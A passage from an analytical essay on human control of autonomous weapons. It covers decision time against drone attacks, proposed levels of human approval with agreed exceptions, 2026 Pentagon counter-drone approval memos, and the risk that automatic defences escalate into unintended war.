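Slow attack drones are harder to tell apart from crewed aircraft, since some fly at about the speed of a light aircraft, but they also give operators more time to decide. The attack drone in the earlier example needed about 17 minutes to reach a town 50 km away. At ten seconds per decision, one operator could judge about 100 drones in that time. If the radar first detected the drones at 5 km, the operator could judge only ten. A large drone attack therefore leaves time for approval if the defender detects it early and has enough operators and interceptors. Small drones can be difficult to detect, so armed forces may not be able to count on detecting them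 early.

### Strict control with agreed exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a system of strict control with exceptions. They start from five levels of human control, adapted from Noel Sharkey:

- A person selects the target and starts the attack.
- A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
- A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
- A program selects and attacks targets, but a person can veto its choices.
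- A program attacks without further human involvement.

By default, every weapon would have to meet one of the first two levels. States could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses, based on the task, the surroundings and how the weapon works. Requiring only a veto would be acceptable for systems that only defend against objects and operate in sufficiently predictable surroundings. The last level would be acceptable only with extremely tight limits on time and space. Abilities that make a weapon less predictable, such as loitering, swarming or learning, would be reasons for stricter control.

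The exception for defence would probably be narrower than the American one, which covers some defences that fire at crewed aircraft. Amoroso and Tamburrini group vehicles with people in them with human targets, and would generally require at least human approval to attack them, even in a simple environment such as the high seas. If air defences followed this principle, Phalanx could fire automatically at a missile, but a Patriot crew would have to approve a shot at a bomber.

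The default matters most for weapons that nobody has thought of yet. Under the Red Cross's 2021 proposal, states would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and would restrict the rest. A new kind of weapon would be legal if it fell outside the bans and met the restrictions. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal, it would need strict human control until states agreed otherwise. Any state that wanted an exception would have to notify the others and explain its legal and ethical reasons.

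One proposal would allow exceptions for weapons such as Phalanx, in the hope of making a treaty more acceptable to military powers. This might work, because these powers are unlikely to give up automatic missile defence. But if exceptions needed unanimous agreement, a rival could keep a country's new missile defence under strict control by refusing consent. Negotiators could reduce this problem by writing the exception for close-in missile defence into the treaty and requiring later agreement only for new cases.

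### Pressure from drones

Drones have increased the pressure to act quickly. In autumn 2025, a military commander told reporters that drone incursions at US bases were approaching two a day, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Allows Drone Defense Beyond US Base Perimeters* (2026). These were unauthorised flights near or over bases, not necessarily attacks, so the figure does not show how often a base would need automatic fire, but it helps explain why the Pentagon wants counter-drone equipment sooner.

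On 28 September 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that legal reviews should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force.

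Hegseth issued a corrected version in November. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". In terms of the threshold formula, this makes officials pay more attention to *L*, the loss that firing could prevent. Under the memo, commanders must also weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, so they still have to consider *W*. But if a refusal needs a signed explanation and an approval does not, a busy official may find it easier to approve.

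The Pentagon says the September memo does not change the existing rules on using counter-drone systems, so it is not an exemption from human approval. It could still make these systems harder for people to stop, because a shorter review gives officials less time to discover that a cut-out is badly placed or a display is misleading. Reusing earlier safety reviews makes sense if a gun is moving from one desert base to another, but not if it is moving to a base beside an airport.

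On this arithmetic, automatic fire is easier to justify against small drones than against most other targets, because a wrong shot might destroy a hobbyist's drone and kill nobody. If the debris had a 1 per cent chance of killing one person and a real attack would kill one person, firing would be better whenever *p* exceeded about 0.01. This assumes that the system can recognise a small drone reliably and that stray bullets fall somewhere safe. Over a town, a net or an interceptor drone might be better than a gun.

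### Could automatic defences start a war?

Scharre worries that opposing autonomous weapons could react to each other faster than people could intervene. He compares this to the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when a leading American share index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. According to the official report, a program sold shares unusually quickly and high-speed trading programs then made the fall worse. Researchers have disputed this account, and prosecutors later accused a London trader of manipulating the market, but most analyses agree that automated trading at least contributed.

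Regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that pause trading when prices fall too quickly. More than 1,000 tripped on a single day in August 2015. Scharre points out that nobody can impose such a pause on two armed forces at war, so each would have to build its own.

The danger depends on whether one side's defence can trigger the other's. If two warships are 10 km apart and each has a gun that fires only at missiles within 4 km, neither gun can start a fight, because neither fires until a missile approaches. Suppose each side instead has a missile battery with a range of 100 km that is allowed to shoot at aircraft that cross a line and to destroy any launcher that fires. The first battery mistakes a patrol aircraft for an attacker and shoots it down. The second battery detects the launch and fires at the first. Both batteries have followed rules that their owners might call defensive,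 but they have started a battle that neither government chose.

To avoid such a chain, armed forces could limit automatic fire to incoming weapons and require a person to approve any attack on a launcher or a crewed aircraft. Amoroso and Tamburrini similarly argue that their own proposal would tie the pace of war more closely to human reactions by keeping people involved in attacks, with an exception for certain defensive systems.

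Scharre's account of Stanislav Petrov illustrates what a person can contribute. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Petrov, the officer on duty, thought that a surprise attack with only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction. He was right. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm. No missile defence was about to fire automatically, and nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done if he had reported an attack. But he relied on an understanding of strategy that no one had built into the warning system.

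There is little direct evidence about how likely this kind of escalation is. *Algorithmic Stability*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a widespread concern that AI could lead to "flash wars". In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) recommended that planners evaluate how new weapons and new ways of using them might escalate a conflict, and called for wargames with additional scenarios. More games would be useful because the result of any one game depends heavily on its scenario, players and rules. Wargames can show how a crisis might get out of control, but they cannot establish how likely that is.

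Other research for the US Air Force, by RAND, found that individual technologies typically contribute to a failure of deterrence but are not its main cause. This gives some reason for caution about the more dramatic predictions. The risk was greatest when several technologies together made older problems worse. On this view, an automatic battery would be most dangerous between two governments that already expected an attack and had little time to consult each other.

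Good defences can also make war less likely. If a battery stops a missile before it hits a city, leaders have more time to find out who fired it and less pressure to retaliate immediately. But they might also feel safe enough to take greater risks, so the benefit is not certain.

The threshold formula can include both dangers. Suppose that shooting down a two-seat jet by mistake has a 1 per cent chance of starting a war that kills 10,000 people. This adds 100 expected deaths to *W* and raises the threshold from 0.02 to about 0.50. If letting a real missile hit the ship carries the same risk of war, *L* also rises by 100 and the threshold falls to 0.34. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a ship in a tense peacetime standoff should need much more certainty before firing than it would once a war has begun.

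Governments can also prepare for accidents. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea, which set rules for ships and aircraft operating near each other. Researchers have proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. It could require each side to announce where its automatic defences are active and to explain a mistaken shot quickly through a direct line. This might persuade the government that was fired on to wait before firing back, though it would not stop the first missile.
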